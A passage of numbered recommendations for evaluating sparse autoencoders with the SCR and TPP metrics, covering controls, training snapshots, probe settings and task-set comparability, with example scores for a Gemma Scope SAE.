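3. To compare similar designs, train several SAEs of each design. Repeating the evaluation measures the noise in the score but not the variation between training runs.
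4. Score a shuffled SAE and a random one with the same L0 alongside the real ones. SCR takes only minutes per SAE, and both controls should come out near zero.
5. Score snapshots from the later part of training. If the score falls while other measures improve, find out why before using it to choose an SAE.
6. Keep the probe's settings fixed. On the artificial data, SCR's correlation with the direction match was +0.79 with the standard batch size of 16 but +0.54 with 64.
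7. Compare scores only if they come from the same set of tasks. The 16,000-feature Gemma Scope SAE scores 0.287 on SCR at *N* = 10 with all eight tasks and 0.208 with only the four based on biographies.
8. Don't rely on TPP alone. On Gemma with *N* of 20 or less, a single run says almost nothing about which of two SAEs is better.
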